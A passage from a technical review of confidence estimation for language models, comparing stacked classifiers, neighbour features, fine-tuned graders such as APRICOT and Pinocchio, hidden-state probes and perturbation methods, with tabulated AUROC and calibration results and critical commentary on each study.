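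That comparison slightly favours the final entropy, because a yes-or-no feature can only divide the chains into two groups, and because Cochran took the final entropy from the same five samples as the answer being marked. A more basic problem with the test of shape is that, for a model trained to reason at length, only about one chain in a hundred passed it, so it gave almost no information about the other ninety-nine.

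## What do more signals or a more flexible classifier add?

The regressions so far each rely on one kind of evidence. Pedapati and colleagues measure how much the answers vary, and Grünefeld and colleagues measure how uncertain the tokens are. Stacking combines such evidence by using existing confidence scores as the features of a small classifier, which learns from labelled answers how much weight to give each score.

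A stacked estimator can beat a single score because it has labels to learn from, because its signals are more varied, or because its rule is more flexible than a weighted sum. When building one, it is useful to know which of these is responsible, because labels take time to grade, signals take time to compute, and a flexible rule is harder to read.

In Althoubi's Qwen3 result, turning reasoning on reversed what a high answer probability meant. A weighted sum, such as logistic regression, can't capture this reversal because it gives the answer probability one weight, positive or negative, with and without reasoning. A decision tree can split on whether reasoning was on, then treat the probability differently in each branch. This is called an interaction, and random forests and boosted trees can find interactions without anyone specifying them in advance.

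### Four ways to combine the same scores

Chauhan and colleagues tested stacking on four target models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their nine datasets cover mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming and long answers. They pooled the two programming datasets for the main comparison, which gives eight settings per model and 32 in all.

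For a short answer, the classifier receives 19 scores. Six come from the answer's own token probabilities, seven from its agreement with ten further answers, and four from both. The other two are verbalized confidence and P(True). For programs, a language model judges whether two pieces of code would always produce the same output. For long answers, the classifier scores each claim separately, and the best single signal is the average probability that a sampled answer implies the claim.

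Besides logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, the study includes a weighted average that Bouchard and Chauhan had proposed a year earlier:

confidence = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where each s is a score between 0 and 1, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. A search program looks for the weights with the highest AUROC on the training answers. Chauhan and colleagues trained all four combiners on 70% of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for 25 random splits.

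The best of the four combiners had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. The exceptions were BigMath with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.85 against 0.86) and SimpleQA with GPT-4o mini (0.78 for both). Chauhan and colleagues point out that they chose the best single score by its results on the test answers, which no real user could do, but they chose the best combiner the same way. The table shows how each combiner does if the user chooses it in advance.

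| Combiner | Mean AUROC over 32 settings | Better than / level with / worse than the best single score | Labels needed to level off (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.794 | 24 / 5 / 3 | 300–500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 25 / 5 / 2 | 200–300, sometimes 500 |
| Weighted average | 0.784 | 24 / 6 / 2 | 100–200 |
| Boosted trees | 0.781 | 19 / 6 / 7 | 300–500 |
| Best single score | 0.771 | | |

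Stacking therefore improves predictions reliably, but usually only a little. Logistic regression beats the best single score by 0.017 on average, though by 0.07 on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead over a score that a user could realistically have picked would be larger, because the best score varies widely from case to case. With stacking, users don't have to know beforehand which score is best. On the two mathematics datasets, P(True) has an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.68 and 0.64 for GPT-4o, whose token probabilities do much better. On SimpleQA, the token probabilities of Gemini 2.5 Pro are barely better than chance (0.54), while agreement between its answers reaches 0.85.

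The random forest beats logistic regression in thirteen settings, loses in seven and ties in twelve. Its largest leads, both 0.05, are on OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on DROP, the reading-comprehension dataset, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two methods tie on the programming problems for all four models.

In an earlier study, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) also tried logistic regression, on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and most of the single scores beat it. This is odd, because logistic regression could have learned any weighted average of the scores. The later study may have got better results because it penalized large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

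Calibration improves more than ranking does. The best combiner had the lowest ECE of any method in 29 of the 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. The weighted average is not as well calibrated. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its ECE is 0.42, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression. Only 31% of the answers there are right, and a weighted average has no constant term to lower all its estimates, so it would need a separate recalibration step.

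### Where more data does not help boosting

On long answers, where every claim gets its own label, logistic regression and the weighted average level off with 10% to 20% of the data. For the dataset about rivers, that is only 50 to 100 answers, but roughly 1,600 to 3,200 graded claims.

On the same dataset, boosted trees got slightly worse as the training set grew. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AUROC fell from 0.675 with 20% of the data to 0.669 with 70%, and with GPT-4o mini it fell from 0.674 to 0.663. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training examples that don't recur in new ones. The drops are tiny, though, and more data normally reduces overfitting.

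GPT-4o answers 93% of the factual questions in HotpotQA correctly, so 700 training examples contain only about 50 wrong answers. Boosting reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.74 for the best single score. When the target model is strong, the number of labelled errors may be a better guide to whether there is enough data than the total number of labels.

### Combining scores without token probabilities

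Chauhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the five short-answer datasets with text-only scores. The combination beat the best single score in 19 of 20 cases. They conclude that text-only combinations are nearly as effective as full ones.

Their own figures suggest a larger cost. Over the 20 cases, the text-only combination has an average AUROC 0.033 below that of the full one. The full combination's average lead over the best single score is 0.031, so losing the token probabilities cancels a gain of about that size. Against the best single score of any kind, the text-only combination wins in only ten cases. Much of the loss probably comes from P(True), which needs a token probability. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text-only combination reaches 0.785 and the full one 0.902, while P(True) alone gets 0.86. (HotpotQA with the same model goes the other way, 0.857 against 0.822.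 But the best text-only score there also beats the best score overall, which is impossible on identical data, so small differences in this comparison deserve little trust.)

A combination can instead use only the token probabilities of the original answer, which requires no extra queries. Combining six scores computed from these probabilities beat the best single score in only 11 of 20 cases, because the scores are too similar to correct each other's errors. On BigMath with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all six have an AUROC of 0.74, and so does their combination.

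### Training on one dataset and testing on its companion

In all of these results, the training and test questions come from the same dataset. Chauhan and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind. They did this in both directions for three pairs of datasets: BigMath and OpenR1-Math, HotpotQA and SimpleQA, and rivers and edible mushrooms. They tested the two programming datasets in only one direction because one of them was small. With four target models, this gave 28 settings.

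The transferred combination beat the best single score on the new dataset in 23 settings, tied with it in two, and lost to it in three by 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the new dataset itself, and in 13 settings it was no lower.

This is encouraging, but AUROC only measures ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 31% of the SimpleQA questions. A logistic regression trained on HotpotQA has a constant term fitted to the higher accuracy, so its scores may rank SimpleQA answers well but still be far too high as probabilities. Users will probably need to recalibrate the scores on labelled answers from the new dataset.

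### The target model's record on similar questions

The signals so far describe one question and the answers to it. Mbacke and colleagues add another kind of evidence, namely how often the target model was right on similar questions in the past. They set aside part of the labelled data as a reference set. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the questions are. For a new question q, the program finds the k most similar questions in the reference set and averages their correctness labels:

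neighbour mean(q) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k) / k.

Suppose k = 5 and someone asks when a certain bridge opened. The five nearest past questions are also about the dates of buildings, and the target model got the first, second and fourth right. The labels are therefore 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the neighbour mean is 0.6. In the experiments, k is 20, and the classifier receives 44 features: the 20 labels, the 20 similarities, and the mean and standard deviation of each list. Even with 20 neighbours, if the target model's true success rate on such questions is 0.7, the neighbour mean will typically miss it by about 0.1.

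The other features are verbalized confidence and four scores, including semantic entropy, that measure how much 20 sampled answers vary. Mbacke and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on all of these and reported the better one. The table gives AUROC for the best single score, then for the classifier.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.743 → 0.770 | 0.697 → 0.741 | 0.693 → 0.710 |
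| Natural Questions | 0.715 → 0.774 | 0.725 → 0.762 | 0.751 → 0.790 |
| SciQ (multiple choice) | 0.895 → 0.911 | 0.837 → 0.874 | 0.769 → 0.843 |
| SimpleQA | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.790 → 0.786 | 0.725 → 0.755 |

The average gain is 0.03. For ECE, the fair comparison is with temperature-scaled verbalized confidence, which also uses labels. The scaled confidence is slightly better in five of the twelve cases, by at most 0.013. The classifier is better in six, and the difference can be large. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, ECE is 0.183 with temperature scaling and 0.040 with the classifier.

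Mbacke and colleagues repeated the test with only verbalized confidence and the neighbour features, so that the target model answers each question just once. AUROC was then 0.015 higher on average than for verbalized confidence alone. Restoring the scores based on sampled answers added a further 0.057. The neighbour features therefore help a little and require almost no extra computation, but most of the improvement came from the sampled answers. No test removed only the neighbour features, so their contribution to the full classifier remains unknown.

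Mbacke and colleagues also gave the classifier the question's raw embedding, which contains more information than the similarities computed from it, but saw no consistent improvement. They guess that using so many extra numbers requires a more complex classifier and much more training data.

APRICOT, the neural baseline, did badly in the same experiments. Its AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.54 and was worse than random guessing in nine of twelve cases. For GPT-4.1 on SciQ its ECE was 0.966, which is possible only if nearly all the answers were right and APRICOT gave nearly all of them a confidence close to zero. Always returning the accuracy on the training examples would have been far better. Something evidently went wrong in training, so the result is poor evidence against neural estimators in general. Mbacke and colleagues ran APRICOT with its default settings and concede that tuning would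 probably help. They used cross-validation to choose the settings of both their regression and their forest, yet they call the comparison fair because their own method needs no tuning.

### Asking for seven ratings in place of one

An estimator can use more signals without sampling more answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to rate their own answers in seven ways, on a scale from 1 to 10. Besides confidence, the ratings cover effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals, a list drawn from psychological research on how people appraise situations. The 38 tasks, which include chess, translation and moral judgement, are split into a standard and a hard group.

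Confidence was seldom the most informative rating. Effort and ability usually predicted correctness better, with high effort indicating a wrong answer, while pleasantness and the other emotional ratings predicted little on their own. Replacing confidence with the best rating for each model raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty. The best rating was chosen with hindsight, as was the best single score in Chauhan and colleagues' study.

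A plain average of the seven ratings was worse than confidence alone by 0.07 to 0.12. Boosted trees trained on all seven beat confidence alone by 0.05 for proprietary models on standard tasks and by up to 0.17 for open models on hard tasks. Random forests gained about 0.02 less in each group. The extra ratings therefore contain useful information, but labels are needed to learn which of them to trust. Logistic regression on all seven also fitted the labels better than confidence did, so at least part of the gain doesn't depend on trees.

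These figures pool very different tasks, so a rating can score well just by being higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for an outside rating of each task's difficulty, and effort, ability and understanding largely remained useful.

### Labels, signals or a non-linear rule?

Training a classifier on labeled answers does little to improve ranking when there is only one signal. Bhattacharjya and colleagues trained a random forest on a single feature, the average log-probability of the tokens, for Llama 3.3's answers to questions about a passage. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.73, and a calibration error similar to ECE fell from 0.272 to 0.074.

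Researchers can also use labels just to choose one of several signals. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), a study of models that handle sound and images as well as text, fits a logistic regression to five signals but switches to a single signal whenever that does better on the validation data. The method often ends up using just one signal.

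Varied signals can help even without labels. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 scores in several ways, with only 100 questions to learn from. It measured performance by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, GPT-4o mini | School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | School mathematics, GPT-4o mini |
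|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Plain average of standardized scores (no labels) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on recalibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Single decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Standardizing subtracts each score's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the scores on a common scale. On trivia, the plain average of the standardized scores equals or beats the best single score without any correctness labels. On mathematics, the average falls behind the best single score, presumably because several of the 19 scores work badly there, and learned weights make up the difference. But 100 labels are not many for fitting 19 weights, and for GPT-4o mini on trivia the plain average is clearly better than the fitted model.

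A smaller experiment in *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) varies the signals while keeping the labels and the linear rule fixed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, the best of four signals alone has an AUROC of 0.844, and a logistic regression on all four reaches 0.878.

The non-linear rule adds the least on average. The random forest's mean lead over logistic regression is 0.006 across Chauhan and colleagues' 32 settings and 0.004 across Mbacke and colleagues' fifteen. In the latter study, the forest does better than logistic regression on Natural Questions for all four target models, but worse on SimpleQA for all four. One possible reason is that SimpleQA provides less data, with less than half as many questions. Another is that a forest can give a neighbour's label more weight when that neighbour is very similar (an interaction), which helps only where close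 neighbours exist.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines an entropy score with a score that predicts correctness, using either logistic regression or a small neural network. Neither method was consistently better across models and datasets. For one pair of signals from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the network's AUROC was 0.891 on trivia and 0.608 on medical questions, compared with 0.888 and 0.667 for logistic regression.

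Bakman and colleagues' decision tree did far worse than any of these. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this is because a single tree depends heavily on which examples it is trained on, and a forest averages out much of that instability.

Sometimes a simple curve can replace the flexible classifier. *Assessing Confidence in Large Language Models by Classifying Task Correctness*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses the similarity between an answer and each other sampled answer as a separate feature. Bhattacharjya and colleagues' random forest uses the same kind of features, and for Llama's answers about a passage their five-number Bayesian formula ranked answers almost as well. The formula assumes that similarities follow one beta distribution when the answer is right and another when it is wrong, and with n similarities s its log-odds simplify to

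log-odds = a + n·b + c × Σ log s + d × Σ log(1 − s).

This formula is a weighted sum of two features, so a person can read it as easily as a logistic regression. In this case, nearly all of the forest's gain over the mean similarity comes from transforming the similarity scale nonlinearly, without interactions. But the formula's probabilities are less reliable than its ranking. On summaries of chats, its calibration error was 0.32 for Llama and 0.91 for Granite, probably because it counts every similarity as independent evidence even though the sampled answers have much in common.

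## How do opaque estimators work?

The random forests and boosted trees above are hard to interpret, but a person chose and named each of their inputs. Other opaque estimators learn their own features. Some give the text of the question and answer to a second language model fine-tuned to predict correctness. Others use the activations that the target model computes while it works on the question.

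### Training a second model on questions and answers

APRICOT, which Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) presented in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, is an early example of the text-based kind. It fine-tunes DeBERTaV3, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The obvious training target is the correctness label, but Ulmer and colleagues got better results with a smoother one:

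1. A clustering algorithm puts training questions with similar embeddings into groups of three or more.
2. A program calculates the target model's accuracy on each group.
3. DeBERTaV3 receives each question with its answer and learns to output the accuracy of that question's group, with squared error as the loss.

One group contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in a pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the target model gets two of them right, the training target is 2/3 for all three, including the one it gets wrong. The groups make less sense for CoQA, where "Who was killed?" appears several times, each time about a different passage.

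Ulmer and colleagues trained APRICOT on 12,000 labelled answers per dataset. The table compares its AUROC with that of the target model's length-adjusted token probabilities.

| | Token probabilities | APRICOT, question only | APRICOT, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Vicuna 7B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| CoQA, Vicuna 7B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
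| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

For GPT-3.5 on trivia, adding the answer improves AUROC by only 0.01, so the estimator mostly predicts which questions are hard. Adding the answer clearly helps in the other three cases. These results are far better than the 0.41 to 0.54 that Mbacke and colleagues got from APRICOT, which supports the suspicion that their training run went wrong.

Training on group accuracy instead of individual labels lowered ECE from 0.13–0.16 to 0.02–0.09. Part of that gain may be artificial, because when Ulmer and colleagues trained on individual labels, they weighted the loss so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall. GPT-3.5 gets 85% of the trivia questions right, so this weighting would make its confidence scores too low. The weighting can't explain much of the gain for Vicuna, whose right and wrong answers are nearly balanced.

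*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic idea with a much larger network. It starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that accepts text and images, and trains a small set of added weights, less than 1% of the total. The prompt gives the name of the benchmark, the name of the target model, the question and the answer. It then asks whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. If z is the score that the network gives each of these two tokens, the confidence is

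P(correct) = e^(z_ii) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_ii)).

This is essentially P(True), except that the grader is a different model, trained for the task. Its training set has 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. Strong models make few mistakes on easy benchmarks, so Hayes and colleagues favoured ones where accuracy is between 20% and 80%. More than half of the responses are to questions with images, where strong models still make many errors.

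On 1,953 held-out responses, Pinocchio's AUROC is 0.863, compared with 0.610 for verbalized confidence and 0.649 for verbalized confidence combined with answer length. (The paper also summarizes the result as 0.88 against 0.65, which doesn't match its main results table.) Pinocchio's ECE is 0.107, compared with 0.299 for raw verbalized confidence. Isotonic regression reduces the ECE of verbalized confidence to 0.009, which makes it better calibrated than Pinocchio, but it still ranks answers poorly.

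The comparison of AUROCs also favors Pinocchio because its prompt names the benchmark, and accuracy ranges from 17% on the hardest benchmark to 88% on the easiest. From the published accuracies, we can calculate that an estimator that ignored the question and answer and returned the average accuracy on the named benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than every baseline in the comparison. Within a single benchmark, where the name can't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, Pinocchio's AUROC averages 0.793 and ranges from 0.557 to 0.958.

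### What does a fine-tuned grader base its score on?

Hayes and colleagues tried to find out by removing parts of the prompt:

| Prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.863 |
| Without the target model's name | 0.850 |
| Without the names of the model and the benchmark | 0.813 |
| Without the question | 0.805 |

They conclude from the last row that the estimator relies on the answer and not only on the question's difficulty. But that test apparently left in the benchmark's name, which is a good guide to difficulty.

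A better test uses the 397 questions that some of the target models got right and others got wrong. Difficulty is the same for every response to a given question, so an estimator that ignored the response and its author would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question. Pinocchio gets 0.726. Some of this could come from knowing which model wrote the response, since some models are right more often than others. Hayes and colleagues therefore moved responses between models while keeping the names in the prompt fixed, and the AUROC was still 0.705. This shows that the response matters, although its style could still indicate that a stronger model wrote it.

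It is less clear what Pinocchio uses in the response. Adding or removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed AUROC by less than 0.02, so hedging alone doesn't explain its performance. It probably doesn't do much fact-checking either. Larger networks store more facts, but versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.857 and 0.863, and a text-only version with 0.8 billion scored 0.861 on the text questions. GPT-5-mini scored only 0.532 when asked to grade the same answers without a reference or special training.

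A fine-tuned grader is opaque because its score doesn't show what produced it. A score of 0.3 could mean that models usually fail this type of question, that the answer is phrased like a wrong one, or that the answer contradicts something the grader learned in its original training. Nobody can trace the score back through billions of weights to find out which. Pinocchio also can't locate the mistake in an answer. When Hayes and colleagues used it to grade individual steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

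### Probing the target model's activations

A linear probe has much simpler arithmetic, since it is just a logistic regression on a hidden state. But a language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a separate hidden state for every token. A probe therefore takes the hidden state h at one layer ℓ and one token t, and calculates

p = sigmoid(w · h(ℓ, t) + b),

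as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does for multiple-choice answers.

The idea dates from 2022, when, according to Ulmer and colleagues, Mielke and colleagues built an estimator that predicted a chatbot's correctness from its hidden states. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced P(IK), for "probability that I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added an output at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the whole model to predict how often its own sampled answers would be right. On trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864.

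To test whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. Each gave an average P(IK) of about 0.47 to questions that only it got right, and about 0.41 to questions that only the other got right. The estimate therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate network on its hidden states. Their data were 6,084 short statements on six topics, half of them roughly true and half false, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. For OPT-6.7b, a model with 32 layers, average accuracy was highest at layer 20, a little past the middle:

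| Layer | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Azaria and Mitchell had expected something like this, because they thought early layers process low-level features of the text and the last layer mainly selects the next token. With Llama 2, accuracy reached 83%. Most of these statements came from tables of facts, though, and detecting a false statement is not quite the same as predicting whether a model's own answer is correct.

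Researchers now usually let the data choose the layer. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate logistic regression to every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on development data. The choice of token depends more on the purpose of the probe:

- The last token of the question allows a prediction before the model answers, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*.
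- The last token of the answer, or the first one after it, includes information about what the model wrote. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fits probes at both positions, as well as at the end of the question.
- *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) shows the model a finished program, asks for a verdict, and uses the token just before the verdict.

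Asking for a verdict takes another pass through the model. Reading activations at the other positions takes almost no extra computation if the system saves them as the model answers. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) uses only signals from the pass that produced the answer. It also keeps only the answers that a judge model grades the same way under three different prompts. This gives cleaner labels but probably makes the test easier by removing borderline cases.

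Probes can easily overfit because they have many inputs. The code-correctness study has 2,560 numbers per hidden state and only 444 programming tasks. With more weights than examples, a probe can normally fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test a probe only on examples left out of its training data.

Another method in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* derives its weights from differences between hidden states. For each problem with both a passing and a failing program, it subtracts one program's hidden state from the other's, which cancels what the two share, such as the problem's difficulty. It then finds the direction in which these differences vary most and scores a program by its hidden state's position along that direction.

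A probe is still hard to interpret. The activations it uses have no names, and many of them rise and fall together, so very different sets of weights can give almost the same predictions. Even a simple suspicion is hard to check by looking at the weights. In the code-correctness study, a probe might have been measuring prompt length, which alone predicts success to some extent. To rule this out, the researchers had to subtract from every activation the part that prompt length could explain linearly, then refit the probe.

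### Testing how easily the output changes

CCPS, from *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), pushes the final hidden state away from the chosen answer and measures how much the output changes, instead of feeding the hidden state directly to a classifier. The theory is that a confident answer should be hard to change.

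For each token of the answer, the program takes the final hidden state h, which the model's output layer converts into a score for every possible token. It calculates the direction d, of length 1, in which the probability of the chosen token falls fastest. It then takes five steps in that direction,

h_new = h + ε × d, with ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20,

and runs the output layer again after each one.

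Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and each unit of ε reduces the gap between their scores by 0.5 (the numbers are invented). If the chosen token starts 9 points ahead, the other one overtakes it at ε = 18. If it starts 3 points ahead, this happens at ε = 6. CCPS calls this distance "epsilon-to-flip". With two tokens, it is the original gap divided by a constant. With many tokens, it also depends on how the output layer represents the alternatives.

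The push happens after the last layer, so it doesn't change the model's earlier computation. The test can show how strongly the model favours a word, but not whether slightly different reasoning would have led to another answer. A falsehood the model has learned thoroughly should look as stable as a true fact.

Other features include the entropy of the original output and the gap between the top two tokens after each push. A small neural network combines the features into a probability. For answers of several tokens, it first detects patterns along the sequence. The table shows averages over four target models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on the exam-question benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. LitCab trains one extra layer to adjust the target model's token scores, and calibration tuning fine-tunes the model to predict whether its own answer is right.

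| | AUROC: CCPS | LitCab | Calibration tuning | ECE: CCPS | LitCab | Calibration tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.812 | 0.720 | 0.589 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 0.742 | 0.655 | 0.545 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

CCPS does best on average in every row, but its lead in AUROC is small when the model has to write out an answer, and calibration tuning ranks these answers better for the two smallest models. Some baselines did suspiciously badly. On multiple-choice MMLU, calibration tuning had an AUROC of 0.516 and an ECE of 0.45 for the largest model, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method.

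CCPS is less opaque than the other estimators here because a person can understand what epsilon-to-flip measures, but a neural network still combines the features. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to see which features mattered. A larger epsilon-to-flip raised the confidence, as expected, but the entropy of the original output was also consistently important, and computing it requires no perturbation. Comparing CCPS with a logistic regression on the original entropy and score gap would show how much the perturbations add.

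### Does a more complex estimator do better on long reasoning?

The same lead authors later compared more than ten designs on much longer outputs in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026). They collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators on 10,000 questions in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning, and tested them on about 52,000 questions from six other datasets in the same fields.

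A program cut each trace into chunks at phrases that signal a change of direction, such as a self-correction. Some estimators used one hidden state per chunk, and others used the text. The table gives averages over the test datasets and target models.

| Estimator | Input | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model's own statement | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Small network, one chunk at a time | Hidden states | 0.598 | 0.197 |
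| Convolution over the sequence of chunks | Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Convolution over the sequence of chunks | Hidden states | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Graph network, chunks linked in order | Hidden states | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Graph network, each chunk linked to all later ones | Hidden states | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| Text encoder | Whole trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text encoder with a layer for chunk structure | Whole trace | 0.670 | 0.148 |

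A convolution slides a small filter along the sequence, while a graph network passes information along links between chunks. Estimators that use the whole sequence clearly do better than those that judge one chunk at a time, but making them more complex helps little. The most elaborate graph network, which describes each link with five numbers, beats the convolution by only 0.003 in AUROC and has a worse ECE. Results vary by 0.02 to 0.04 between target models, so even the text encoder's lead is modest.

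In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results, the text encoder with chunk structure has the best ECE and is within 0.002 of the best AUROC. They see a "persistent trade-off" between ranking and calibration because different estimators come first on the two measures, but so small a gap in AUROC hardly supports one. Recalibration could also lower the ECE of whichever estimator ranks best.

None of the estimators is good enough to rely on, partly because the test is hard. It uses datasets that the estimators have never seen and calculates AUROC within each one, so recognizing an easy dataset doesn't help. Pinocchio's 0.793 within benchmarks is therefore a fairer comparison than its 0.863, although Pinocchio was trained on the same benchmarks it was tested on. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited every estimator to 3.2 million trainable parameters, so they did not test fine-tuning on Pinocchio's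 scale. They cut off the target models' output at 4,096 tokens, which may be too short for some reasoning models. If so, part of the task was to detect that a trace had stopped before reaching an answer.

### Labels, access and cost

| Estimator | Labelled answers used | Access to the target model | Training | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedapati and colleagues' logistic regression | 1,000 | Text | Fitting eleven weights and a constant | 25 answers from the target model |
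| APRICOT | 12,000 | Text | Fine-tuning a small model on one GPU | One pass through the small model |
| Pinocchio | 32,419 | Text | 2–3 hours on four GPUs | One pass, about 0.1 seconds on a GPU |
| Linear probe | 444 to 7,227, including test cases | Activations | One logistic regression per layer | Almost none if the activations are available |
| CCPS | A large mix of standard question sets | Weights and activations | 10,000 steps of 32 examples | One gradient and five runs of the output layer per token |

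Some estimators perform nearly as well with fewer labels than researchers used to train them. Pinocchio reached 96% of its full performance with 5,000 examples and 91% with 2,000. Its labels also train a single network that covers seven target models, while APRICOT's labels cover only one.

Hand-built features based on sampling need few labels but a lot of computation for every answer. Fine-tuned graders need many labels but little computation per answer, so they make more sense for a system that answers many questions of a similar kind. A probe needs few labels and little computation, but using one requires running the target model and saving its activations, which most users of commercial models can't do.

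## Do a model's hidden states add to what simple features already show?

Getting access to a model's activations is worthwhile only if they contain information that simpler features miss. A probe's AUROC can't show whether they do, because activations also reflect properties that anyone can measure without them, such as prompt length and question difficulty. If long prompts and hard questions both tend to produce wrong answers, a probe can score well just by detecting length or difficulty.

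*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* controls for prompt length. Removing the linear effect of length from the activations lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and more flexible models of length, such as a random forest, did no better.

Prompt length therefore doesn't explain most of the probe's success, but problem difficulty still could. The programming tasks are divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study has no baseline that uses the tier. Even after the correction for length, the probe could still detect that a problem is hard when its prompt is of average length.

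### Measuring the gain over a baseline

A more direct test is to build the best estimator possible without hidden states, add the hidden states, and see how much AUROC rises on held-out questions. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline).

Their baseline combines five kinds of information: which answer the model chose, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, signals from token probabilities and repeated sampling, and the text of the prompt. A logistic regression turns each kind into a score, and a second regression combines the five scores. To measure how much a probe adds, they include its score as a sixth input and refit the second regression.

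The tests used two computer security tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of a software weakness or an attack technique and must give its catalogue identifier. In the second, it answers multiple-choice questions.

| Task and target model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
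| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| The same, with Llama's full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states reach their highest AUROC, 0.944, on the identifiers, but they add almost nothing there because the identifier that Qwen wrote is enough for 0.983. Part of the reason is that an answer counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as correct. The same identifiers can also appear in both the training and test data, which lets a classifier learn many of them individually.

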